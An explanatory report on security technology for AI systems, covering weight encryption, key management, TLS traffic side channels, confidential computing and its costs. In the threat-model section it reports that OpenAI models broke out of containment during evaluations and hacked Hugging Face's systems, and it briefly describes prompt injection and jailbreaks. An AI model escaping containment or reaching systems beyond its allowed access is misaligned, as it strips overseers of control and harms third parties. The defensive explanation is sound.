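# AI assurance technology for security: hardware protection, privacy-enhancing tools and AI firewalls

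## AI assurance technology and the threats it answers

AI assurance technology is software, hardware and services that help organisations manage the risks of AI systems. It ranges from programs that test a chatbot for bias to metal casings around a chip. Some of it is for security, which means protecting an AI system and the data people give it from anyone who would steal, read or manipulate them. Security tools include encryption, processors that block even the machine's operator from part of their memory, tamper-resistant enclosures, monitoring devices inside the hardware, methods of calculating on private data, and AI firewalls, which check and filter what goes into a model and what comes out.

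Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware are decades old. The idea of grouping them with AI firewalls under one name is recent.

### Where the category comes from

Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco investment firm, used the term in a market report. In July 2024 Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, took over its definition to argue that the UK should build an industry around these products. They divided the field into five areas: alignment technologies, which aim to make AI systems pursue their developers' goals; security solutions for AI systems and infrastructure; tools for auditing; tools for managing risk, such as incident response software; and digital authentication, such as watermarks on AI-generated images. Much of this, they wrote, did not yet exist at scale. Under "security solutions" they gave seven entries:

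- Logging and monitoring devices in the hardware, which look for network activity typical of an AI training run. The worry is that someone steals chips and trains a malicious model on them.
- Tamper-proof enclosures, which should prevent the theft of chips without slowing them down. "Tamper-proof" is optimistic. Practical enclosures either show afterwards that someone opened them or react at once, usually by erasing keys.
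- Confidential computing and homomorphic encryption, both described as ways to train a model without ever decrypting its weights (the numbers learned in training). That holds for homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers. Confidential computing does decrypt the weights, inside a sealed-off area of the processor.
- Privacy-enhancing technologies with access control, which let a cloud company grant permissions to particular firms or people. The term usually means something wider: any technique that allows the use of data while limiting what anyone learns about it. Homomorphic encryption is itself an example.
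- Better data encryption, so that nobody can read sensitive data during transmission. Data on a disk needs the same treatment.
- AI firewalls, which check the inputs and outputs that pass through a model's programming interface. The threat in view is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.
- Defensive AI, meaning AI systems that protect businesses and critical infrastructure from cyberattack.

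Unlike the other six entries, which protect the AI system itself, defensive AI uses AI to protect something else. The analyst firm Gartner makes the same distinction. Its definition of "securing AI" covers tools that protect models, applications and their use, and excludes security products that merely contain AI (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*). The discussion from here on covers the six entries that protect AI systems.

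### The forecast and the market since

Juniper also forecast that the market would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. For this 170-fold rise, the market would have to more than double every year for seven years. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculated that British firms could earn almost $24 billion a year by 2030 if they took the same share of this market as they had of global cyber security, about 8.5%. Juniper was not a neutral forecaster. DNV, which has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund, describes the firm as investing exclusively in AI assurance.

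Later estimates are far smaller. Gartner (2026) puts spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026 and forecasts almost $4.8 billion for 2027 and almost $7.7 billion for 2028. Juniper's forecast, assuming steady growth, implies about $14.5 billion for 2026. The comparison is rough because Juniper included alignment, auditing and authentication, while Gartner counts software and platforms and so probably misses most of the hardware. Nearly half of Gartner's 2026 total is also labelled "other". ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* cites a Dell'Oro Group forecast that the market will grow from virtually zero to nearly $8 billion by 2030. Analysts are clearly defining the market differently, since some value it at almost nothing and others at billions. Even so, reaching $276 billion from Gartner's 2028 figure would take a 36-fold rise in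 two years, so the 2024 forecast is best read as a reflection of expectations at the time.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance of any kind, 84 of them specialists, and that together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) projected that this contribution would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued at its past rate. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gave £18.8 billion for the same year if barriers to AI adoption fall.

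Security is a small part of AI assurance technology. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) found 111 firms that clearly sell security for AI, up from 66 a year earlier. Only 32 specialise in it, and together they have about £69.4 million in revenue and 417 staff. The analysis could not determine how much the other 79 earn from AI security.

### Protecting a system and showing that it is safe

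A hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records. The model belongs to a developer that keeps its weights secret, since anyone who copies them can run the model without paying or asking permission. The hospital and the developer rent GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, from a cloud company, so the records and the weights are both on machines that neither of the two owns.

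The hospital, the developer and the cloud company do not fully trust one another. The hospital does not want the developer or the cloud company's staff to read its records. The developer does not want either of the others to copy the weights. The cloud company runs software it did not write, on expensive chips, beside other customers' workloads, and does not want to be blamed for a leak it could not detect. These concerns are reasonable even if none of the three means harm, because each relies on employees, suppliers and passwords, any of which can fail.

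Suppose the cloud company encrypts all its disks. The records are now safer, but the hospital can't tell, because the summaries it receives would look the same if the company had forgotten to switch the encryption on. The hospital has only a line in a contract to rely on. The encryption protects the system but gives the people who depend on it no evidence that it does.

Assurance, in the strict sense, means "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold, according to one definition in the *security assurance* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary. DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) similarly describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. It distinguishes people's trust in a system, which they may have for bad reasons, from trustworthiness, which depends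 on the system and the evidence for it, and from justified trust, which is trust based on reliable evidence. The hospital with the encrypted disks may well have a trustworthy supplier, but it doesn't have reliable evidence for its trust.

The US research organisation MITRE defines assurance more broadly than NIST, as a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Assurance Landscape*). Under MITRE's definition, a good lock is part of assurance, not just the thing being assured, as it is under NIST's. The term "AI assurance technology" follows the broader usage, so a product can carry the label without providing evidence to anyone.

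Evidence is hard to get partly because firms withhold information that outside assessors need to judge a system. The UK government found that they do this for commercial reasons or because they fear that sharing too much will put their systems at risk. Certificates also give buyers little help. Some exist for AI assurance skills, but as of September 2025 no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued them. The government also called the quality of the goods and services on sale unclear.

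Providers also sell services that produce evidence about a system's security without protecting it, and this seems to be what the market does best. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 AI security providers for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), and the service they named most often was penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weak points. Such a test shows the client how the system stood at the time, but doesn't fix the weaknesses it finds. No single service for deployment, maintenance or end of life was named more than a handful of times, although these stages matter most to the hospital, which is using a finished model.

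Some tools do both jobs. A chip that supports confidential computing shields the data and can also sign a report on what it is running, which the hospital can check for itself. This procedure is called attestation.

### What attackers want

Model weights are the asset with the most thorough threat analysis. A 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, identified 38 distinct attack vectors, or ways someone might steal the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, one co-author's company. Weights are hard to guard because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

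User data is the hospital's main concern, and thieves do steal it. In October 2026 a financially motivated criminal group broke into Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, and stole billing information and the credentials that programs use to log in to one another. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that attackers got in again later that month and also took datasets. The harm extended to customers of the software company Notion, which had used Fireworks as a supplier.

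Model behaviour is also an asset, which attackers can corrupt but not steal. For instance, they can get a model to obey an instruction hidden in a patient's referral letter. Gartner expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions) will exploit prompt injection and weak access controls.

The chips are also valuable, both in themselves and for what people can train on them. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its model Kimi on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A stronger casing won't prevent remote use, which is one argument for monitoring.

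A developer's know-how is also at risk. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same kind of analysis to research ideas and training methods and identifies 44 attack vectors. Encrypting documents helps a little, but some insights can be picked up from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, and none of the tools described above can prevent an engineer from sharing them in conversation.

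### Who the attackers are

A protection means little without a threat model, a statement of which attackers, with what access, it has to withstand. Five kinds recur.

Unlike an outside hacker, who has to break in, a malicious user already has an account and misuses it. The user may try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The user may also attempt distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training a copy on them. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Encrypting the weights does not protect against distillation, because the answers come from the developer's own service.

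An insider works for one of the parties and may hold the keys. The cloud operator controls the machine, so it can normally inspect the memory of whatever runs there. It makes sense to treat even one's own supplier as an attacker, because whoever breaks into the supplier gains its powers. In the second Fireworks breach, the intruders first attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and reached those machines through it.

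A state can do all of this at once, with more money and patience, and can also recruit insiders or tamper with equipment before delivery. Nevo and colleagues account for these differences by grading attackers, from opportunistic criminals up to well-resourced national operations, and defining five security levels. A buyer can then ask a vendor which attackers a product stops, which is more useful than asking whether it is "secure".

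These five do not include the model itself. In July 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI models had broken out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the tools here are designed to protect the model, and an enclosure or an encrypted disk does not affect how a model behaves.

### The three states of data, and some cryptography

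Data is always in one of three states. It is stored when it is on a disk or backup tape, in transit when it moves over a network, and in use when a processor is calculating with it. The hospital's records pass through all three within seconds, and each state has different protections.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can restore it. The key is a long random number. A common length is 256 bits, which allows 2^256 possible keys, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. That is too many to guess, so attackers try to steal the key or trick someone who has it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and restore data, and it is fast, which suits large files such as model weights. Public-key encryption uses a linked pair of keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. This lets two parties who have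 never met set up a shared secret over an open network.

Encryption hides data, but other tools, such as hashes, are needed to show that nobody has changed it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 256 bits whether the file is one page of text or a huge set of model weights, and changing a single character gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the approved model's weights file, anyone who can read a copy can compute its hash and check that the two match.

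A digital signature links a file to its signer. The developer signs the file's hash with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature does not keep the file secret or make its contents true or safe, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything.

Standard cryptography protects stored data and data in transit well, but data in use is harder to protect. A processor ordinarily needs unencrypted data to calculate, so the machine has to decrypt both the weights and the patient's record before it can write a summary. During that time, both are readable in memory that the cloud operator controls. Disk encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, and an encrypted connection protects against an eavesdropper, but neither stops the operator from reading the decrypted data. Confidential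 computing and homomorphic encryption are designed to close this gap, as is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

The table matches each tool to the assets it protects and the attackers it counters. Federated learning trains a shared model while each participant, such as a hospital, keeps its records on its own systems and sends out only changes to the model. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result.

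| Tool | Asset | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and in transit | Weights and user data | Outside hackers who steal a disk or tap a line; insiders without the key |
| Confidential computing | Weights and user data in use | The cloud operator, its staff, and anyone who has broken into its systems |
| Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures | Chips, and the keys and data inside them | Insiders, thieves and states with physical access |
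| Monitoring in hardware and network links | Chips, and weights on their way out of a data centre | People who use stolen or smuggled chips; insiders; states |
| Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation | User data in use, and in some designs weights | The cloud operator; the other parties to the calculation |
| Differential privacy | Individual records in training data | Users who probe the finished model for what it remembers |
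| Federated learning | Training records | A developer or cloud operator that would otherwise hold them all in one place |
| AI firewalls | Model behaviour, and user data the model might reveal | Malicious users; outsiders who plant instructions in documents or web pages |

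## Encrypting weights and data in storage and in transit

If the hospital's model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, the whole model is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied it could use the model for free. Many safeguards are part of the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also strip them out and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though an unnoticed theft would not be on record.

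### Envelope encryption

The simplest protection is to encrypt the file with one key and keep the key somewhere safe. The safest place is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-protected device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. But HSMs are made for small jobs, and passing 140 gigabytes through one at every restart would be slow. Cloud companies therefore use two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. With Amazon's key service, as AWS's *Generate data keys* describes it, the steps are:

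1. The developer requests a data key. The service generates a random one and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted ("wrapped") under a master key in the HSM.
2. The developer's software encrypts the weights with the readable copy and then deletes that copy from memory.
3. The software stores the wrapped copy next to the encrypted weights.
4. To load the model, a server sends the wrapped key to the service. If the access policy allows that server to use the master key, the HSM unwraps the data key and the service returns it.
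5. The server decrypts the weights and deletes the readable key again.

The disk holds the weights encrypted under a data key, and the data key encrypted under a master key. Someone who steals the disk can't decrypt either without the master key, which according to AWS never leaves the hardware security module (HSM) unencrypted. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, also attaches a tag to the data so that decryption fails if anyone has altered the file.

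*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance from government security agencies, recommends encrypting stored model weights, outputs and logs, and keeping the encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM).

Encrypting the weights means the developer has to guard a 32-byte key instead of a 140-gigabyte file, but anyone who can log in to an account authorised by the key service's policy can request the key. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted file format for weights, assumes that the attacker has the complete file and that the key service is trustworthy. It leaves the protection of that service out of scope. That is reasonable for a file format, but in a real deployment much of the remaining risk is in the key service and its policy.

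### Who may use the key

Role-based access control assigns permissions according to the job a person or system does. For example, it can let the server that answers the hospital's requests decrypt the data key but deny that permission to an engineer who maintains the billing page. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends using it alongside encryption to protect weights.

Some developers also require a second person to approve access to weights. In May 2025 Anthropic described a system in which an employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second person to approve. The permission then expires automatically. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of the five security levels that Nevo and colleagues defined, suggests enforcing the rule cryptographically by splitting knowledge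 of the encryption key. In the simplest form of splitting, one custodian holds a random string R as long as the key K, and the other holds K XOR R, which combines the two bit by bit. Neither string alone gives any information about K, but XORing them restores it.

Key rotation means replacing keys on a schedule. *Recommendation for Key Management*, a NIST draft (Barker and Barker, 2025), gives recommended lifetimes for different types of key. Envelope encryption makes the master key quick to change, because the developer re-encrypts only the data key, not the 140-gigabyte file. However, rotation does not undo a leak, because someone who already has the data key can still decrypt old copies of the file.

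Logging means recording every request to unwrap a key, with the account, machine and time. The records are useful only if a person or program examines them and a thief can't delete them.

| | Stolen disk | Stolen password | Dishonest employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope encryption | Makes the disk unreadable, unless a readable key is on it too | No help if the account may unwrap the key | No help if the employee may unwrap the key |
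| Access by role | No effect | Limits the thief to what that account may do | Keeps out staff whose jobs don't involve weights |
| Approval by two people | No effect | The thief must also fool or hack a second person | The employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague |
| Key rotation | Makes the disk permanently useless once the owner destroys the old master key | Protects newly encrypted files, but not old copies | Same as for a stolen password |
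| Logging | No effect, since the thief reads the disk elsewhere | Can expose unusual requests | Deters, and helps to trace the theft |

The last column is the weakest. Anthropic put "sophisticated" insiders outside the scope of the security standard it was implementing, and it defined them broadly as anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights. Anthropic is open about this gap, while some developers have made no public commitments on securing weights at all, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough to keep out a state's recruits, which is one reason their draft relies on dual approval.

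### Setting up an encrypted connection

The hospital sends its records to the model over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary web browsing. The hospital's computer and the server first agree on encryption methods, and the server presents a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms that a public key belongs to the server's web address. The two machines then work out a shared secret key without sending it, and use that key to encrypt later messages with fast symmetric encryption.

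Two machines can agree on a secret in public, as an example with small numbers shows. Both start from the numbers 5 and 23, which anyone may know. The hospital's computer picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The server picks 15 and by the same method sends 19. The hospital's computer then raises 19 to the 6th power, the server raises 8 to the 15th, and both get a remainder of 2 after dividing by 23. The results match because both calculations amount to raising 5 to the power of 6 × 15. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19, but needs the 6 or the 15 to get to 2. Trial and error would find them here, but no ordinary computer can find the secret numbers when they are as large as those used in practice. The server also signs its part of the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate, so that an impostor can't take its place.

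TLS protects data only until it reaches the machine at the other end, which has to decrypt the request to process it. That machine is often a gateway that the cloud company runs in front of the model, and the data travels on from there unencrypted unless someone encrypts it again. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) calls chatbot traffic over TLS "end-to-end encrypted". In messaging apps, that phrase usually means that the company running the service can't read the messages, but here the company is one of the ends, so it can. A hospital that sends records to a chatbot can use the certificate to check whose server it has reached, but not to find out what happens to the records afterwards.

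For links between a developer's own sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They leave open whether this is enough against a state attacker. Their draft requires anything as large as the weights to travel between sites on encrypted physical media instead.

### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

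A large enough quantum computer could recover the secret numbers in the key exchange. No such machine is publicly known, but a state can record the hospital's encrypted traffic today, including the public part of the key exchange, and store it until one is available. If patient records have to stay secret for 30 years, a quantum computer built 20 years from now could expose them while they still need protection.

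Weights are usually less exposed to this threat than records, because a 20-year-old stolen model is unlikely to be worth much. The encrypted weight file is also harder to attack, because the best known quantum attack on symmetric encryption only roughly halves the effective length of the key. A 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps to find. The weak point is any public-key cryptography used to protect the symmetric key.

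NIST has published replacement algorithms based on problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. FIPS 203 covers key agreement, and FIPS 204 and 205 cover digital signatures. Barker and Barker added all three to NIST's draft key-management guidance in December 2025, and AWS already offers FIPS 204 signatures in its key service. For the hospital, replacing key agreement is more urgent than replacing signatures, because an attacker can't use a forged signature to impersonate a server in a conversation that has already ended. Anything the hospital sent before the switch stays at risk, since it may have been recorded under the old encryption.

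### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the text but not its length, because an encrypted message is normally longer than the original by a fixed amount. An eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider therefore sees a sequence of message sizes and pauses that depends on the reply.

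*Whisper Leak*, a study by two Microsoft researchers (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), tested whether this is enough to identify the topic of a conversation. The researchers sent 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timings alone and tested them on 20 phrasings held back from training. Their score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. Guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. (The paper's text gives the figure as 98%, but only 12 models in its results table are above that.) Models from Google and Amazon leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%.

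A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the attack would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that it would catch a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. But the 100% figures seem to be based on finding no false alarms in about 2,300 unrelated test conversations, which can't rule out several in 10,000. When the attack has to catch half of the target conversations, the projected precision for four models drops to 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm in that test set would produce. Microsoft describes the numbers as projections limited by the test data. On the other hand, the attack improved with more training data, and someone who watches the same user for weeks has more to work with than one reply.

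The study measured three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, a model on which they worked relatively poorly:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text of varying length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Adding fake messages keeps replies fast but doubles or triples the traffic. Microsoft now adds random text on its Azure service and considers the attack no longer a practical risk there. Microsoft is judging its own fix, but a score of 92.9% is less alarming than it sounds, because in the main test a model that scored 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% at 10% recall. At that precision, nearly every alarm would be false.

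McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

Later work suggests the problem is wider than one topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models. Their classifier used only the replies' traffic and picked the right type of request out of six, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time, against 17% by chance. About 85% of the time, it also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on. These results come from a laboratory setting in which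 the researchers ran the models on their own server, used only 60 prompts, and gave the classifier examples of every category in advance. Still, the classifiers drew on sizes, timing and grouping together, so hiding only one of these is unlikely to be enough. *NetEcho* (2025) goes further and reconstructs the approximate wording of replies from encrypted traffic, with many errors.

An easy partial defence for the hospital is to have the service send each patient summary in one piece, since nobody needs to watch it appear word by word. An eavesdropper would then see only the total length and the delay. Microsoft's advice to users includes using non-streaming models.

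### The model must be decrypted to run

In every arrangement described so far, the server at some point holds readable weights. The key service can withhold the data key until a machine proves by attestation what software it runs, and limits on outgoing traffic can slow a theft, but the weights and the patient's record are still unencrypted while the model writes its summary. Thiergart and colleagues want decryption to happen only inside the AI chip, out of reach of the rest of the machine, and note that current commercial chips do not fully meet their requirements. On a standard rented server, whoever controls the machine can copy the weights straight from memory without a password, a second approver or a logged request to the key service.

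## Confidential computing: running a model in encrypted memory

Cloud companies usually divide a physical server into several virtual machines (VMs), each of which works like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor starts the VMs, gives them memory and processor time, and can normally read everything in them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor with encrypted memory that neither the hypervisor nor the machine's operator can read. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE that can show by attestation what it is running.

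Intel and AMD both sell server chips that can turn a whole VM into a TEE, using technologies called TDX (Intel) and SEV-SNP (AMD). The developer can put the operating system, the serving software and the decrypted weights inside this confidential VM, and the cloud company can still start, stop and charge for it.

### How the chip shuts out the operator

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), written by three employees of the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, describes the AMD version in detail. A small separate processor on AMD's chip, the secure processor, generates a random key for each confidential VM. The memory controller, which moves data between the chip and the memory modules, uses that key to encrypt data leaving the chip and decrypt it when it returns. The chip works on readable data, but the modules hold only ciphertext (encrypted data), and the hypervisor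 never receives the key.

Encryption alone would let the hypervisor change what the VM reads, because the hypervisor controls which physical page each address in the VM maps to. Suppose the developer dismisses an engineer, and the VM saves a new list of authorised users at address A. The hypervisor can't read the list, but it could map address A to a page that holds the old list, and the engineer could log in again.

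SEV-SNP keeps a table that records which VM owns each page, the address where the page belongs, and whether the VM has accepted it. If the hypervisor swaps a page for another, the hardware marks the new one as not accepted. The VM's next read of that address then raises an error, and the VM should shut down. The processor also checks the hypervisor's writes against the table, so the hypervisor can't overwrite the page with old ciphertext.

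### From power-on to the release of the weight key

The developer keeps the weights encrypted on disk and wants its key service to release the key only to a confidential VM that runs approved software. On an AMD server, the start-up goes like this:

1. Before the main processor cores start, the secure processor runs a short program that AMD fixed in the chip at manufacture. This program is the root of trust, the component from which all later security checks start. It checks that the next piece of firmware is genuine, and that firmware checks the pieces after it.
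2. The hypervisor loads the VM's first software, including the Linux kernel and its settings. The secure processor hashes this software page by page.
3. The VM connects to the key service, which sends it a random number. The VM requests an attestation report that includes this number, and the secure processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets in the chip.
4. The key service, acting as verifier, checks the signature, the random number, and the hardware and software that the report lists.
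5. If everything matches, the key service sends the weight key over the encrypted connection, and the VM decrypts the weights.

Checking firmware before it loads keeps unapproved firmware out. Measured boot records hashes of what the machine loads, so an outsider can find out what was loaded, but it doesn't block anything. AMD can check its own firmware but can't approve every customer's software, so the secure processor only records hashes of that software.

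The secure processor builds the measurement as a chain, updating a running value D for each page:

D(i) = SHA-384( D(i−1), SHA-384(page i), address, page type, permissions )

The final D is the measurement in the report. Each value includes the one before it, so loading the same pages at different addresses or in a different order gives a different result.

The signing key depends on both the chip and its firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD links the versions. The secret for version 7 is a hash of the secret for version 8, which is a hash of the secret for version 9, and so on up to a root secret in the chip. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so version 7 can't produce the key for version 8. An operator who installs old firmware with a known flaw can therefore sign reports only with the old version's key, and a verifier that requires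 version 8 will reject them.

The verifier first checks the report's signature. AMD issues a certificate for each chip's signing key, and the verifier follows the certificates back to AMD's root key and checks that AMD has not revoked them. These checks show that the report comes from a genuine AMD chip.

The random number shows that the report is fresh. Without it, the operator could send an old report made before it tampered with the software. The VM can include 64 bytes of its own data in the report, enough for a 32-byte random number and a 32-byte hash of the public key for its encrypted connection. The hash ties the connection to the report. Without the hash, the operator could forward a genuine report from one VM and collect the weight key in another.

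The verifier then compares the report with expected values. The measurement must equal one that the developer computed in advance from the approved software. Computing it in advance is possible only if building the software twice gives identical bytes, including any timestamps inside files. Debugging mode must be off, because it lets the hypervisor decrypt the VM's memory, and the firmware must be recent enough.

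The hospital can run the same checks before it sends any records, but it has to know which software a 48-byte measurement belongs to. Public logs of software releases are one way to find out.

A valid report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the developer's program copied every patient record to an outside server, its report would be just as valid. The measurement covers only what the VM loads at start-up. The VM loads the weights later, so the measured software has to check their hash itself. A report from Monday also can't show whether someone broke in through a software bug on Tuesday.

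### From the CPU to the GPU and the whole rack

The GPU needs protection as well as the CPU, because the model runs on the GPU. In Nvidia's confidential computing mode, the GPU starts in a protected state, encrypts its traffic to and from the confidential VM and produces its own attestation report. The key service then has two reports to check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this arrangement for Nvidia's B200 GPUs with Intel TDX.

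The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so the CPU places an encrypted copy of the data in shared memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. A newer standard called TDISP lets the VM check a device's identity and firmware and then give it direct access to private memory. Current AMD chips support TDISP for suitable devices, but it was not yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

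Large models need several GPUs, which exchange partial results over fast links that Nvidia calls NVLink. The hospital's 140-gigabyte model would need at least two H100s, older Nvidia GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The partial results depend on the patient's record, so an unencrypted link could reveal information about it. B200 GPUs in confidential mode encrypt this traffic.

Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, is its first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. This matters for models too large for one server. On the B200 system, confidential mode prevents GPUs in different servers from sending data directly to each other, as they normally would, so the data has to go through the CPUs of both servers.

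### What the protection costs

Published figures for the loss in speed range from under 1% to well over 40%. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a single H100 from Google Cloud and ran two models with and without protection. They report that throughput, the number of tokens per second across all users, fell by 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

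Those percentages are larger than the actual falls because Wang and colleagues divided the difference by the confidential result, not the normal one. With protection, Mistral's throughput fell 15.0%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and Qwen's fell 17.5%, from 994 to 820. The published figures are useful for planning because they equal the extra capacity a company needs to make up the loss. Users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first token. The larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 without protection.

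Asad and Grunseid found both much larger and much smaller losses on B200 GPUs:

| Set-up | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34 to 39% |
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, patched, replies of 2,048 tokens | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, patched, replies of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, patched, replies of 256 tokens | About 14% |

The GPU calculates at almost full speed. The delays come from communication, including the instructions that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each instruction passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. In a test with vLLM, a widely used serving program, producing the next token for eight users took about 185 instructions. That adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, which is close to the measured slowdown. Recording the instructions once and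 replaying them as a single bundle reduces this delay. In a simplified test program, bundling all the instructions cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Standard software also loses time waiting for data to be copied. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still collecting the previous one. In confidential mode, SGLang, another serving program, waited for each copy to finish, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU could continue.

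The "under 1%" figure comes from a model with 72 billion weights and the 39% figure from one with 8 billion. A larger model spends longer on each token, so a fixed delay adds a smaller percentage, and the table may overstate the benefit of the patch. But the patch clearly works. In another single-GPU test, it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which is about the same as without protection.

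Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting the links between GPUs, which reduces their bandwidth by 10 to 18%. Reading the prompt slows most, so the overall delay is proportionally smaller when the reply is long. Summarising records is more affected because it has long inputs and short outputs. The hospital could avoid the problem by using a single B200, which has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Training involves constant traffic between GPUs, and two of the test models took 11 to 13% longer per step.

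The H100 results lie between the B200 extremes, which may be because the software was partly tuned. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went, and the two studies used different chips and models. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that benefits from a low figure, but they also published the bad results and compared each pair of runs on the same machine. The software accounts for most of the difference, so a buyer should ask which software a quoted figure applies to.

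### Why someone at the memory modules can defeat it

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Someone monitoring the memory modules can see when a value is written to the same address again. If a location only holds "yes" or "no", there are only two ciphertexts to tell apart. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers used this to build a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data.

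The encryption also lacks freshness, meaning that the processor can't tell whether the data it reads is the latest version. If someone puts back an older ciphertext, it decrypts normally. AMD's page table stops the hypervisor from doing this because the processor checks the hypervisor's access, but a device between the processor and the memory modules bypasses those checks.

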